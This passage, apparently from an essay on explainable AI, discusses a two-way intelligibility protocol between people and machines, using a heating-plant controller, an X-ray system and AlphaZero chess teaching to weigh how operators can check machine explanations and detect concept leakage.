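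### Letting each side object

Teaching and explaining usually go in one direction, from the machine to the person. Baskar and colleagues propose a protocol for two-way intelligibility, in which the person and the machine exchange predictions and explanations. Each side compares what it receives with its own prediction and explanation, and ratifies it if they agree. If they don't, it can revise its own model until they do, refute what it received, or reject it without taking it further. The exchange is intelligible to one side if that side ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects, and it is two-way intelligible if this is true of both sides.

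Suppose the heating controller closes a valve and gives low demand as its reason. The operator refutes the reason because a flow meter shows high demand. If the controller can find a model that fits the operator's evidence, it revises its decision or explanation, and the operator may then ratify the result. The radiologist ratified 17 of the X-ray system's explanations, refuted 11 and rejected 2, but that system had no way to use the corrections.

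Refuting an explanation doesn't count as understanding it under this definition, although Baskar and colleagues elsewhere treat refutation as a sign of intelligibility. They exclude it because the protocol records only the type of response. A person may refute a mathematical proof because one step is wrong or because the whole proof makes no sense to them, and the protocol records both as the same response.

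There is good evidence that machines can use what people tell them. Baskar and colleagues describe experiments in drug design that gave neural networks chemists' knowledge of molecular structures, such as common rings. This knowledge improved one type of network on 71 of 73 datasets and another on 63. Chemists still could not understand the resulting models.

However, a person and a machine can agree on a wrong answer. The proof that the protocol fits Baskar and colleagues' signs of intelligibility assumes that a person or machine who revises to reach agreement also performs better. If the operator's flow meter at the heating plant were stuck, a controller that always deferred to the operator would replace a correct decision with a wrong one, and the exchange would still count as two-way intelligible. The protocol allows for an infallible source that can settle such questions, but at a plant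 the right answer often becomes clear only after the operator has acted.

### In the control room

An operator with three minutes to decide whether to reopen a valve has no time to learn a new concept, so any teaching has to happen in training, as it did for the grandmasters. They are among the world's best chess players and could analyse each position in depth, but after the teaching they still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles. A plant's owners may also retrain its controller, which could move the unnamed region and make what the operators learned out of date.

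Named concepts are much quicker to use. An operator can read "mild night, low demand, pump slow" in a few seconds and compare it with the instruments. This is the kind of refutation Michie and Johnston wanted, and it works well against errors like the missed patch on the X-ray.

This check does not detect leakage. If the panel shows a mild night as the reason for closing the valve, the operator can confirm with a thermometer that the night is mild. The explanation is still false, because the valve closed because of the forty readings. No instrument in the control room would reveal this, but an engineer could find it beforehand by changing the encoder's 88 percent to 100 percent on an evening that everyone agrees is mild. If the valve then closes, the controller was responding to something other than mildness.

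Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable because AlphaZero plays better than any person. But operators trained in the same way would learn to agree with the controller even when it was wrong. Their instructors should test them on new evenings, including some on which the controller made a mistake, and compare them with operators who studied the same training evenings without explanations. Otherwise nobody would notice if the explanations did harm, as they did in the Island Game.

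Designers who can't name everything a controller uses could still tell operators when the named concepts don't fully explain a decision. The controller could make each decision twice, once with all its information and once with only the named concepts, each set to yes or no. If the two decisions differed, the panel could show, for example, that the named concepts alone would have left a valve open. The operator would know that the familiar reason was not enough, but not what the real reason was.
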